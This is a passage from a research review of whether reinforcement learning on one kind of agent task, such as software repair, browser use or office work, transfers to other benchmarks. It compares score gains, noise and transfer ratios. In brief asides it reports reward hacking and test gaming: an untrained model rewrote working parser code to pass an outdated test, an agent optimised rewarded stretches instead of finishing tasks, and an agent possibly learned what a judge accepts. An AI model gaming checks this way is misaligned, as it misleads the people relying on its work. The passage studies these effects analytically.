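| Plain | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
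| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The details raised the average held-out score in all six cases, with little loss of performance in the training environment. Of the 15 individual held-out scores, 11 rose and three fell. For the plain checkpoint, Liu and colleagues report relative improvements of 33% to 43%, but their published success rates imply only 20% to 30%.

The treatment mostly limits damage. Across the 15 scores, it reduced the average loss from 6.8 points to 4.0, and only one score ended above its level before RL. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that a coding agent's score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is counted. Averaging over three seeds and four checkpoints reduces this noise, but the tables don't report the spread between seeds.

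It is also doubtful that richness caused the improvement. The added details make observations both longer and more varied, and the amounts added suggest that variety matters more. From the warmed-up start, WebShop agents saw about two extra sentences on a product page and a couple of extra entries in a list of results, a small addition to states of about 3,000 characters. ALFWorld agents saw about 16 extra sentences, added to much shorter states. Yet the held-out average rose by 4.4 points for the WebShop agents and by only 1.2 for the ALFWorld agents. An agent may benefit because it can no longer count on every page looking the same. Training another copy with the same irrelevant text in every observation would show whether length alone has any effect.

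Later work also suggests that imperfect observations are useful. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models in simulated service jobs where users could be vague and tools could fail or return truncated, misleading or redundant results. They disturbed up to half of the attempts and made the disturbances harder as the agent improved. On six sets of noisy tasks, the 8B model averaged 25.9%, compared with 22.1% after the same kind of RL without noise. They also report gains on the undisturbed versions of the tests. The study did not isolate the effect of richness, since the agent had to work around faults as well as ignore clutter and may also have learned some recovery.

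If variety is what helps, new environments should help more than superficial changes to existing ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this. Several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, benefited more from extra environments than from extra tasks or attempts.

### What the supervised warm-up protected

The SFT warm-up data covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. In the covered environments, later RL in a different environment lowered the warmed-up checkpoint's scores much less than the plain checkpoint's. After RL in Sokoban, the plain checkpoint's WebShop score fell by 19.4 points and the warmed-up checkpoint's by only 4.3. After RL in WebShop, their ALFWorld scores fell by 15.0 and 4.9 points, respectively.

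The pattern reversed in Sokoban. After RL in ALFWorld or WebShop, the plain checkpoint's Sokoban score rose slightly, while the warmed-up checkpoint's fell by 4.3 and 5.1 points, respectively. Before this training, the warmed-up checkpoint scored 14.1% and the plain one 12.5%, so the warm-up itself had not lowered the score. But it seems to have made the skill more vulnerable to the RL that followed.

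A little exposure to an environment was enough to protect a skill. WebShop made up about 4% of the warm-up data, and the ALFWorld and WebShop examples were the model's own attempts, including failed ones. Liu and colleagues infer that familiarity with how an environment responds can protect a skill, even without expert demonstrations. They recommend a broad mixture and a cautious amount of warm-up for developers who don't know where an agent will work.

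Researchers disagree about why SFT makes models forget. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives, for a simplified model, that SFT reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, while RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training tasks. That would explain why performance drops in an environment the demonstrations don't cover. *RL's Razor* (2025) instead attributes forgetting to how far training shifts the model's output probabilities on the new task, regardless of the training method. The size of this shift alone does not readily explain why the warm-up protected some environments but left another vulnerable, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the size of the shift and forgetting.

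The harm may also be reversible. In *Everything in Moderation* (2026), additional training before SFT and RL cut one reasoning score by 38 points, but after both later stages the model scored about the same as one that had skipped the additional training. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no broad later training. Sokoban was also the only uncovered environment, so the evidence for harm is limited to two comparisons.

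### Reasoning before acting

All the agents so far wrote out their reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated the runs with agents that gave only the action, and most held-out scores fell, some almost to zero. Without reasoning, ALFWorld agents from the plain start scored slightly higher in ALFWorld (77.0% against 73.0%) but much lower in WebShop (0.8% against 15.2%).

Sokoban gives the clearest example of learning that stays in the training environment. From the warmed-up start, agents without reasoning gained 60.7 points in Sokoban, compared with 35.7 for agents that reasoned. But they did worse in the other three environments, scoring 9.2% rather than 20.0% in ALFWorld, for example. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents that act without reasoning can master an environment through shortcuts, and that writing out each step makes agents less likely to rely on shortcuts.

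The exceptions were mostly in tests on Sokoban, where three of five scores were higher without reasoning. The agents that trained without reasoning also took the tests without it. An 8-billion-parameter model might do badly on an unfamiliar shopping site just because it has to act without thinking, whatever RL taught it. The study reports no scores for the starting models without reasoning, so we don't know how much of the collapse came from training.

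## A software-trained agent on the web, and a browser-trained agent on other devices

Xi et al. and Liu et al. trained small models in simple text environments. Agents that train on real code or full websites are closer to what developers now build, and two of them differed greatly in how far their gains extended beyond their training environment. SA-SWE-32B, which trained only on software repair, gained 15 points on a software benchmark but less than 2 points on average in other kinds of work. UI-TARS-2, which did most of its RL in a web browser, improved at least as much on desktop and phone tasks as on websites.

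### Training on software repair

*SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained SA-SWE-32B from the open model Qwen3-32B using RL alone. The training tasks were about 4,500 bugs from R2E-Gym, a collection of real bug reports and the code they concern. The agent made eight attempts at each bug, with up to 50 turns in each. The algorithm was close to GRPO but did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a lone success on a hard task got less extra weight than it would under GRPO. Updates skipped attempts that ran out of turns or context, so that training would not discourage long attempts.

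Untrained agents were bad at finding the faulty code. They tended to read files chunk by chunk when a search command would have been quicker. With only a shell, they left most of the training bugs unfixed (50 of 64 in one example), so RL had few successes to learn from. Cao and colleagues therefore built a search tool that uses the code's parsed structure as well as its text and ends each result with suggestions about what to search for next.

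The harness also gave hints when an attempt was going wrong. It suggested alternatives when a command failed, corrected malformed tool calls, prompted the agent to look again at failed edits, and warned the agent when it was about to run out of steps or context. Practice with such hints might teach an agent to recover from errors, or only to follow advice. Cao and colleagues did not measure recovery separately, so we can't determine which from their scores.

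Over 125 training steps, the agent went from 18 turns and three searches per attempt to 25 turns and four searches. The search tool encouraged further searches, so some of that increase may come from the agent following that encouragement. For the test on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, the researchers removed the tool, leaving only a shell and a file editor. The agent still solved 39.4% of the tasks, compared with 24.4% for the original model.

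### The same agent in other kinds of work

Cao and colleagues then tested the agent on three other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, including system administration and some software engineering. BrowseComp-Plus contains questions that require repeated searches of a fixed document collection. WebArena has tasks on working websites, such as a shop and a forum.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Gain (points) | Extra tasks solved | Standard error of the gain (points) |
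|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 24.4 | 39.4 | +15.0 | 75 | 2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 80 | 13.75 | 16.25 | +2.5 | 2 | 5.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 18.1 | 19.4 | +1.3 | about 11 | 1.9 |
| WebArena | 812 | 15.8 | 17.0 | +1.2 | about 10 | 1.8 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much each gain could vary by chance, assuming the scores before and after RL are independent single runs. Only the SWE-bench gain is clearly larger than its estimate. On the other three benchmarks combined, the agent solved about 23 more tasks out of 1,722 after RL, a gain of 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.3 points.

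The estimate may overstate the noise, because both models attempted the same tasks and tasks differ in difficulty. But agents also vary a lot when they repeat a task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times on SWE-bench Verified in one harness, and its score ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% with no training between runs. They also tested DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained by RL on the R2E-Gym bugs. It solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt but only 15.5% in all five attempts. Scores also depend on the harness. DeepSWE's developers reported 42.2% in their own setup, while Cao and colleagues measured 36.4% in theirs. That difference is more than twice as large as any of SA-SWE-32B's three gains outside software repair.

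All three scores rose, which is weak evidence for transferable agency because it would happen about one time in eight if training had no effect. Still, it contrasts with the losses that Liu and colleagues found after narrow training. The agent also searched more on BrowseComp-Plus, which has nothing to do with code, and its average number of turns there rose from 3.68 to 4.6.

A skeptic can point to how small the gains are. They average 1.7 points, so the transfer ratio is 1.7 / 15, or about 11%. The original model failed more than 80% of the tasks on each of the three benchmarks, so it had plenty of room to improve. The extra searching added a quarter more turns but only about 11 more correct answers out of 830.

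RL on tasks with tools may also commonly make agents work for longer. In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of the open model gpt-oss-20b on software repair, web research and everyday applications. Average responses grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens in software repair, from under 3,000 to about 40,000 in web research, and from 1,000 to over 5,000 in the applications. Success rates rose in all three. The software agent had only a shell, so agents can learn to investigate for longer without a special search tool. The researchers did not test any copy outside the domain it was trained on. SA-SWE-32B's extra turns on BrowseComp-Plus suggest that the habit can carry over to another domain, but searching for longer is of limited use if the agent doesn't know what to look for.

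### Thirty-two desktop tasks

Cao and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in applications such as office programs, an email client and an image editor. The model read a text description of the screen and wrote short Python commands to move the mouse and type. It trained on 32 tasks of varying difficulty. Training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on the validation tasks improved little or not at all. The researchers concluded that the tasks were too hard for this model and that what it learned did not generalize well beyond its training environments.

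This failure is at the easiest level of transfer, to new tasks in the same environment, so it doesn't favor either hypothesis. The most likely explanation is that 32 tasks are few enough to memorize, as the CoinRun agents memorized their 100 levels.

Small models can improve at desktop work with suitable training tasks. *CUA-Lite* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which RL on an existing set of desktop tasks did not raise a 4-billion-parameter model's held-out score. After the researchers switched to synthetic tasks in LibreOffice, an office suite, the score on OSWorld's LibreOffice tasks rose from 32.8 to 38.6. But the new training tasks used the same applications as the test, so this gain also shows transfer only to new tasks in those applications.

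### Training in a browser

UI-TARS-2, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, operates computers by looking at screenshots and then clicking, typing and scrolling. It is much larger than SA-SWE-32B, with 230 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), its RL tasks included two kinds of browser work:

- Finding information. The agent had to answer questions with the most revealing clues removed, such as which record label signed a band described only by its members' home towns and how they met. It had no search API and had to read everything from screenshots. A judge model compared its answer with the correct one.
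- Operating websites. These tasks covered 690 sites and had no reference answers, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged each attempt from its text history and last five screenshots. It was a fairly good judge but too often accepted failures.

The researchers compared the model before and after RL on Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites), OSWorld, and AndroidWorld (116 tasks in phone apps).

| Benchmark | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Gain (points) | Share of earlier failures removed |
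|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 83.7 | 88.2 | +4.5 | 28% |
| OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 | +4.5 | 8% |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6 | 73.3 | +8.7 | 25% |

If the gain on live websites counts as the held-in gain, the transfer ratio is 1.0 for desktops and 1.9 for phones. These ratios overstate the transfer, because the agent was already close to the maximum score on websites and so had little room to improve there. In the last column, the phone result looks about as good as the website result, and the desktop result looks much weaker. The OSWorld gain was 4.5 points; the technical report's figure of "nearly 10.5%" is relative to the starting score.

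Across the desktop and phone tests, the agent solved about 27 more of the 485 tasks. The gain is 5.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.2, so the evidence is stronger than for SA-SWE-32B but still not decisive.

A bigger problem is that desktops and phones were not new to UI-TARS-2. Before RL, it trained partly on demonstrations from earlier UI-TARS models, which already worked on both. ByteDance's annotation system also had separate environments for computer and phone use. RL in the browser may therefore have improved skills the model already had.

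It isn't clear that browser training alone produced the gains. The researchers ran several RL stages from the same starting model, covering browsing, games, terminal and other tool use, and further domains, then averaged the resulting models' parameters. The OSWorld and AndroidWorld scores they give as evidence of transfer are the same as the finished model's headline scores, so some of the improvement could come from the models trained on domains other than browsing.

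### Training only on invented websites

In *InfiniteWeb*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of the same idea. They had GPT-5 write working websites, such as shops and booking services, and trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small predecessor of UI-TARS-2, with RL on 600 tasks, all on these sites. The agent's success rate rose from 23.0% to 28.7% on Online-Mind2Web, from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld, and from 6.4% to 10.3% on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark.

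The OSWorld scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.0 points, so the 6.9-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain also grew with training, from 2.8 points after 200 tasks to 5.2 after 400. The average transfer ratio is about 0.95, again using Online-Mind2Web in place of the training environment. The true ratio is probably lower, because live websites already differ from the invented ones.

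OSWorld includes tasks in the Chrome browser, where the agent gained 14.0 points, but the agent also improved outside the browser. It gained 17.3 points in the image editor GIMP, 13.3 in the email program Thunderbird and 11.0 on operating system tasks. It gained almost nothing in spreadsheets (1.1) or presentations (0.1).

To find out what had carried over, Zhang and colleagues looked at tasks that the original model failed in every run and the trained agent solved in every run. One task was to switch a code editor's language to Arabic. The original model scrolled through the list, didn't see Arabic and gave up after 5 steps, while the trained agent tried typing, scrolling and starting again until it found the option. Another task was to install Spotify, and the original model stopped at the search results. In a third, the original model attached a file to an email and then spent 11 steps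 opening and closing the file picker, while the trained agent finished in 5.

Transferable agency is supposed to consist of general habits like persistence, finishing the job and avoiding loops. These examples are the most direct evidence for it from the browser-training experiments. But they come from a search for successes, so they don't show how often the habits helped. The agent gained only 2.2 points overall in the code editor.

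### Websites the agent has never seen

Testing a web-trained agent on new websites is a smaller change than testing it on a desktop, and the gains have been much clearer. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) assembled 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real websites. Its 1,167 test tasks were each on a different site, and none of those sites appeared in the training set. RL raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that can read screenshots, from 26.2% to 42.9%, a gain of about 195 tasks, which is far too many to be chance.

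The strict separation matters because training data can overlap with a benchmark, which is how *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) explains a competing agent's gain on Online-Mind2Web. Live websites can also block agents. *WebHarbor* (2026) found that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. It uses offline copies of 153 websites, with 30 kept out of training, and reports that a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with RL on the copies generalizes to unseen tasks.

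The 42.9% is the WebGym agent's highest test-set score during training, so it is slightly optimistic. The same kind of GPT-4o judge graded both training and test attempts, so part of the gain could come from learning what the judge accepts. Moving from one website to another is in-domain transfer by Liu and colleagues' standard, but a prior tied to individual sites could not have produced this result.

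Variety in training seems to have been important. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from training, the best test score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. About 150,000 tasks remained, and the agent made only about 36,000 attempts, so the loss did not come from repeating the same tasks. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three websites, each in six designs from different eras of the internet, with the same tasks across designs. Text-based agents trained on only one design became brittle on the others, although they learned by imitation rather than RL.

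Allowing the WebGym agent fewer steps per task in training also helped. Bai and colleagues cut the limits from 15, 30 and 45 steps for easy, medium and hard tasks to 10, 20 and 30, and the best score rose from 38.2% to 42.9%, with gains on hard tasks too. The researchers suggest that a tight limit stops training from rewarding successes that come only after long, aimless exploration. This seems to count against the view that long attempts teach agents to recover, since the agent did better on unfamiliar sites after training with fewer chances to recover. But even the hard tasks took only about 12 steps on average, so the finding may not hold for tasks that take hundreds.

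### How much the shared screen explains

Browser training carried over to desktops and phones far better than training on software repair did to the web. The simplest explanation is that UI-TARS-2 and its predecessor used the same interface on every device, looking at screenshots and clicking. SA-SWE-32B went from editing code in a shell to operating web pages, so both its tools and its subject matter changed.

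Changes in UI-TARS-2's behavior fit this explanation. During browser RL, its reasoning before each action became shorter and it needed fewer steps to operate websites, whereas SA-SWE-32B took more turns as it trained. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* suggests that an agent needs less deliberation once it can predict the right action on the screen, which sounds more like skill with an interface than better planning.

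Skill with an interface is not enough to complete whole tasks. In *Back to Basics* (2026), agents practiced individual web interactions, such as dragging, but the improvement did not automatically carry over to full tasks. The researchers therefore added a separate planner to break each task into interactions that the agent had practiced. The combined system gained 19.4 points on held-out sites and between 9.3 and 20.0 points on three outside benchmarks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B stopped giving up early after browser RL, so that training probably taught it more than how to click accurately.

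The interface alone doesn't easily explain the 32-task experiment either. Qwen3-8B used the same kind of desktop and the same commands in training and validation, but hardly improved on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues' agent, trained on hundreds of tasks across many sites, improved in applications it had not trained on. The models and methods differ too much for a fair comparison, but the contrast suggests that a shared interface helps only when the training tasks are varied enough.

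ByteDance's researchers also found some transfer between interfaces. They trained one model to answer the same kind of research question in two ways, through the screen alone and with additional tools, and trained others on a single interface. On screen-only tasks, the mixed model beat the model trained only on the screen, despite seeing half as much screen-only data. Because the tools differed but the type of question did not, the mixed model must have learned something about research that did not depend on clicking. This was an easier test than using an unfamiliar interface, though, because the model had practiced with both.

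The two directions also differ in the models' earlier training. Both UI-TARS models were trained on desktop and phone data before their browser RL, while SA-SWE-32B was a general-purpose model trained directly on software repair. The reverse of Cao and colleagues' experiment would be to train an agent only in a browser and then test whether it can fix bugs through a shell. UI-TARS-2 scored 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but it had also trained with a terminal and other software tools, and ByteDance gives no score from before RL.

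## Office tasks that improved software engineering

In August 2026, Mehta and colleagues published an experiment that nearly reverses Cao and colleagues' test. They trained an agent on office work, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules, and then tested whether it could fix software. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 difficult software issues, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although none of the training tasks involved software engineering. This is stronger evidence for transferable agency than any of the earlier experiments provide. But the agent began by imitating a model that codes well, and it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from that.

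The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments and presents this task collection as one of its own. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that such environments teach general skills, but they also disclose most of the weaknesses discussed below.

### Two stages of training

The starting model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model that has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them at a time. The 363 training tasks fell into 27 categories, including documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and file management. The agent used tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software, and often had to combine several tool servers in one attempt. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 turns with tool calls. A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie,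 Mehta and colleagues, 2026), breaks down one successful attempt with 42 tool calls and counts 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep.

The original model was too weak to learn much from pass-or-fail rewards. With four attempts per task, it fully solved only 16.8% of the training tasks at least once, so on most tasks RL would have had no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones. The researchers therefore started with SFT on 3,000 trajectories from Kimi K2.6, a stronger open model, keeping only those that met more than 90% of a task's criteria. They then trained the agent with GSPO, an RL algorithm related to GRPO, for one pass over the same 363 tasks, with eight attempts at each.

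Mehta and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. They chose it partly because earlier research suggested that it preserves more of a model's other skills than full training does. This may help explain why they saw gains on every outside benchmark, while Liu and colleagues mostly saw losses.

### Partial credit and a minimum reward for effort

Each task has a program that checks the final files and other results against a list of criteria. In RL, the reward was the share of criteria the agent met, so an attempt that met eight out of ten earned 0.8. Attempts that met fewer than half could instead receive a minimum reward for effort:

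e = 0.05 × min(tool calls, 6) + 0.05 if the attempt ended normally + 0.05 if it used several different tools

The agent received whichever was higher, e or the share of criteria met. An agent that met one criterion out of ten but made twenty calls to several tools and ended normally would earn 0.40 instead of 0.10. An agent that made one call, gave up and met no criteria would earn 0.10. Among poor attempts, training therefore favored working over giving up. But when e was 0.40, the agent earned the same reward whether it met none of the ten criteria or four, so RL couldn't reward progress in that range.

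With these changes, the share of training tasks that produced any reward in four attempts rose from 16.8% to 82.7%. Mehta and colleagues abandoned an earlier design that rewarded stretches of each attempt, because the agent learned to do well on those stretches instead of finishing the task.

More RL on the same tasks didn't help. The training reward fell during a second pass, and performance got worse again in a third. The researchers suspect overfitting and suggest adding new tasks instead. Overfitting normally raises the training reward, though, so the RL may have become unstable.

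### Gains near and far from office work

Three of the outside benchmarks are fairly similar to the training tasks. Toolathlon has long tasks across many applications, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and BFCL-V4 tests whether a model calls functions correctly. SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2, a newer version of the command-line benchmark in the previous section, are less similar. Each transfer ratio below is the gain on a benchmark divided by the 17.5-point gain on the held-out office tasks.

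| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Transfer ratio | Share of earlier failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 | – | 19% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 | 0.55 | 12% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 | 0.30 | 12% |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 | 0.20 | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 | 0.33 | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 | 0.16 | 5% |

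The average ratio is 35% for the three near tests and 25% for the two far ones. Both are well above the 8% in Xi and colleagues' experiment and the 11% for SA-SWE-32B.

Toolathlon accounts for the whole difference between the near and far tests. Without it, both groups average 0.25. Toolathlon is also the least independent test, because the training collection, which Surge AI calls "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", was inspired by it and reused some of its tool servers and definitions. Training included no Toolathlon tasks or graders, but an agent could have improved on Toolathlon by learning how those particular tools behave. Habits tied to the training environment should help more with customer service and function calls than with software repair, so the equal averages count in favor of transferable agency.

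The ratios are imprecise because the holdout has only 40 tasks. The agent went from 4 passes to 11, a gain of 17.5 points with a standard error of about 8.5 points. If the true gain were 9 points, the ratio for SWE-Bench Pro would be 0.64, and if it were 26 points, the ratio would be 0.22.

The software gain is more secure. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent solved about 42 more tasks than before. Ritchie and colleagues list 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies that only the original model solved about 35 others. A split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good. (The counts may come from slightly different runs, since the same list has 12 newly solved holdout tasks and 27.5% of the 40 holdout tasks is only 11.) For another model, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that SWE-Bench Pro scores vary by about 1 point between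 runs. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks out of 89 and could easily be noise.

### Four habits

Mehta and colleagues propose four habits that an agent could learn from reconciling a library catalog and would also need for fixing a parser. Ritchie and colleagues illustrate how each habit can fail with an imaginary task, in which an agent reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to cancel.

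| Habit | What the agent has to do | How it could fail in the subscription review |
|---|---|---|
| Goal formation | Choose a next step that serves the whole task | It converts every contract to a monthly cost, which hides that an annual one renews next week |
| Working state | Keep track of the facts that matter | It sees that most use of a tool comes from automated accounts, but carries only human logins into the comparison |
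| Goal stability | Keep to the original requirements while solving a local problem | It cancels a cheap tool to meet the budget and breaks another tool that depends on it |
| Verification | Check the thing that actually matters | It checks a spending list for consistency, but not whether the list includes purchases on employees' own cards |

The clearest pair of real cases concerns goal stability. In one office task, the agent had to plan a student's schedule using only second-year courses. The original model wrote down this rule and correctly excluded STAT1010. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added STAT1010 and wrote that every course met the rule. The trained model chose a second-year course instead and moved another course to balance the semester.

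In one software task, the agent had to change a parser so that it preserved characters such as line breaks. The original model wrote working code, but then found an old test that expected the parser to remove a final line break, and changed the code to pass the test. The trained model recognized that the test conflicted with the request and kept its code. This is a good sign for transfer, because an agent that had only learned to satisfy whatever check it could see would have changed its code to pass the test.

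But the researchers chose these examples from 103 tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had solved. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for the point where each failed attempt went wrong, and the researchers developed the four categories as they compared cases. The categories are so broad that nearly any failure would fit at least one. A useful check would be to give Claude Opus 4.8 the roughly 35 software tasks that the original model solved and the trained model failed, without revealing which model had been trained. If the original model appears to have the better habits in those cases, the four categories may only describe successful attempts in general.

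### Changes across 731 software tasks

Measurements over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid this selection problem, since they include failures as well as successes.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to read or search files, per run | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Retrieved text already seen in the same run | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Files changed by both the agent and the reference solution | 2.69 | 3.08 |
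| Mean lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Runs with a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Position of the first test, as a share of the run's commands | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Runs where the agent edited again after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

Most strikingly, the agent ran more tests, even though the reward had no term for running them and the office tasks had no code repositories. The agent may have learned to check spreadsheets and then begun checking code, as would be expected if training teaches general agency.

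The measure counts only standard test programs, such as pytest. An agent that wrote its own short script to reproduce a bug would not count as testing, so some of the rise could be a switch from improvised checks to standard ones. The fall in added lines is also hard to interpret without a median. A few runs that left large generated files behind could greatly raise the original model's mean. The trained model may just be cleaning up such files, which is a smaller achievement than writing more precise code.

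Even if the habit of formal testing transferred fully, the benefit was much smaller than the increase in testing. About 262 more runs included a formal test, but the agent solved only about 42 more tasks. SA-SWE-32B's extra searches also transferred more fully than its success did.

### A teacher that can code

The most serious rival explanation is that the student copied the teacher's working habits in the first stage of training. Kimi reports that K2.6, the teacher, scores 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, 66.7% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 50.0% on Toolathlon, all far above the student's scores even after training. A model that good at coding probably has careful working habits, and it may use them on spreadsheets too. The student could have learned those habits from the teacher's office trajectories and applied them to code. In that case the habits would still be general, but the long office tasks would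 only have passed them on, not created them.

Student models pick up their teacher's style. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the order and mix of actions in coding agents, using a measure on which lower numbers mean more similar behavior. A student trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from its teacher by 0.25, while models from different generations of one family differed by 0.52. The student-teacher result comes from a single pair of models, both working on code. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) is more relevant to transfer because it tested a different environment from the one used in training. Learning from a teacher in a simulated alchemy world also changed how the student planned in a farming world that the teacher's training had not covered. But it could not produce planning patterns missing from the student's pretraining data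 for the farming world.

Imitation alone, without RL, can also raise scores in neighboring domains. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), SFT on command-line trajectories raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench from 5.8% to 13.0%. In the other direction, *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on software trajectories and raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 47.0% to 50.0%, about as much as Mehta and colleagues' agent gained on the previous version of the benchmark. However, command-line work and software engineering are much closer to each other than office work is to software repair.

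Transfer alone is not enough reason to credit RL with the gains. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. SFT transferred less well than RL when it had one correct solution per problem, but about equally well when it had as many attempts to learn from as RL had used. SFT on a mixture of solutions from two models transferred better than RL. The tasks were single questions, so the result may not hold for agents.

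Some evidence suggests that RL did more than refine habits learned from the teacher. Surge AI also tested versions trained with only SFT or only RL on the office holdout and the three tool-use benchmarks. In the trajectories it compared, the agent began making several independent tool calls at once only after RL. On one library task, the original and SFT-only models both gathered the right evidence but never wrote the required file. After RL, the agent recovered from a wrong assumption about a spreadsheet, wrote the file and checked its contents.

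Surge AI did not include the software benchmarks in that comparison, and Mehta and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to separate the two stages. Running the SFT-only model on SWE-Bench Pro would be an easy way to narrow the possibilities. A score near 26% would suggest that the gain came from the teacher, while a score near 20% would suggest that it depended on RL.

### Rewarded effort, a familiar shell and a weak starting score

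The minimum reward for effort may explain part of the improvement on tool-use tasks. On Toolathlon's office category, the original model solved nothing in an earlier evaluation and the trained model solved 16.5%, which could be mostly because the trained model was more likely to start and finish tasks. This explanation fits the software results poorly, because the effort reward stopped growing after six tool calls and the original model already used more than 25 commands per software task just to read and search files. Training could still have made the agent more likely to end its attempts properly, but the measurements above don't capture this.

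The agent used programmers' tools in training, even though it had no software engineering tasks. The training categories included terminals and the bash shell, and agents wrote small scripts to process spreadsheets. The agent also worked through shell commands on SWE-Bench Pro, so familiarity with the shell could have helped, much as the shared screen may have helped UI-TARS-2. Removing the terminal tasks from training would show how much this familiarity mattered.

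The original model may also have been performing below its ability. Qwen reports that the same model scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, 72.2% on BFCL-V4 and 79.5% on τ²-Bench, all higher than Mehta and colleagues measured even after training. In *SWE-growth* (2026), the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B solved 192 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (26.3%), the same share as the trained 122-billion-parameter model. The setups differ, so these scores are not directly comparable, but they raise the possibility that training partly fixed a problem with how the model worked in Mehta and colleagues' setup. During training attempts, for example, it sometimes repeated malformed tool calls until it ran out of context.

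One possible cause is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. Mehta and colleagues used it for their main scores, although Qwen recommends some randomness. Greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the gains on the three tool-use benchmarks were slightly larger in an earlier evaluation that used randomness and four attempts per task. That evaluation did not cover software engineering.

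All of these results come from one training run on one model. The researchers did not train a second copy of the model on an equal amount of software work, so there is no direct measure of how the gain from office training compares with the gain from software training. Surge AI's separate experiment with coding tasks is not a direct substitute because it started from a different model.

### Customer support without a teacher

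Six months earlier, the same group had found transfer after training with RL alone. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. A judge model scored each final response against expert-written criteria.

After one pass over the training tasks, the agent's success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon, 7.4 on the retail part of τ²-Bench and 4.5 on a BFCL test of parallel function calls, for transfer ratios of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.39. The Toolathlon gain, averaged over three runs, is large compared with the variation between runs. The agent also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%.

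Transfer between different kinds of tool-based office work therefore does not require imitating a teacher. However, the retail test is close to the training environment and the study included no coding benchmark, so it does not show whether RL on office tasks could improve software engineering without a teacher.

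## Short coding tasks and multi-hour builds: whether task length matters

The experiments so far changed the kind of work between training and testing, but researchers can also change only its length. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an agent on ordinary coding tasks and tested it on software projects that could take an expert up to 400 hours. The agent completed 5 of the 20 projects, compared with 1 before training. RL may have taught it to plan and recover over long stretches, but better work on individual steps could also explain the improvement.

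### How small improvements add up

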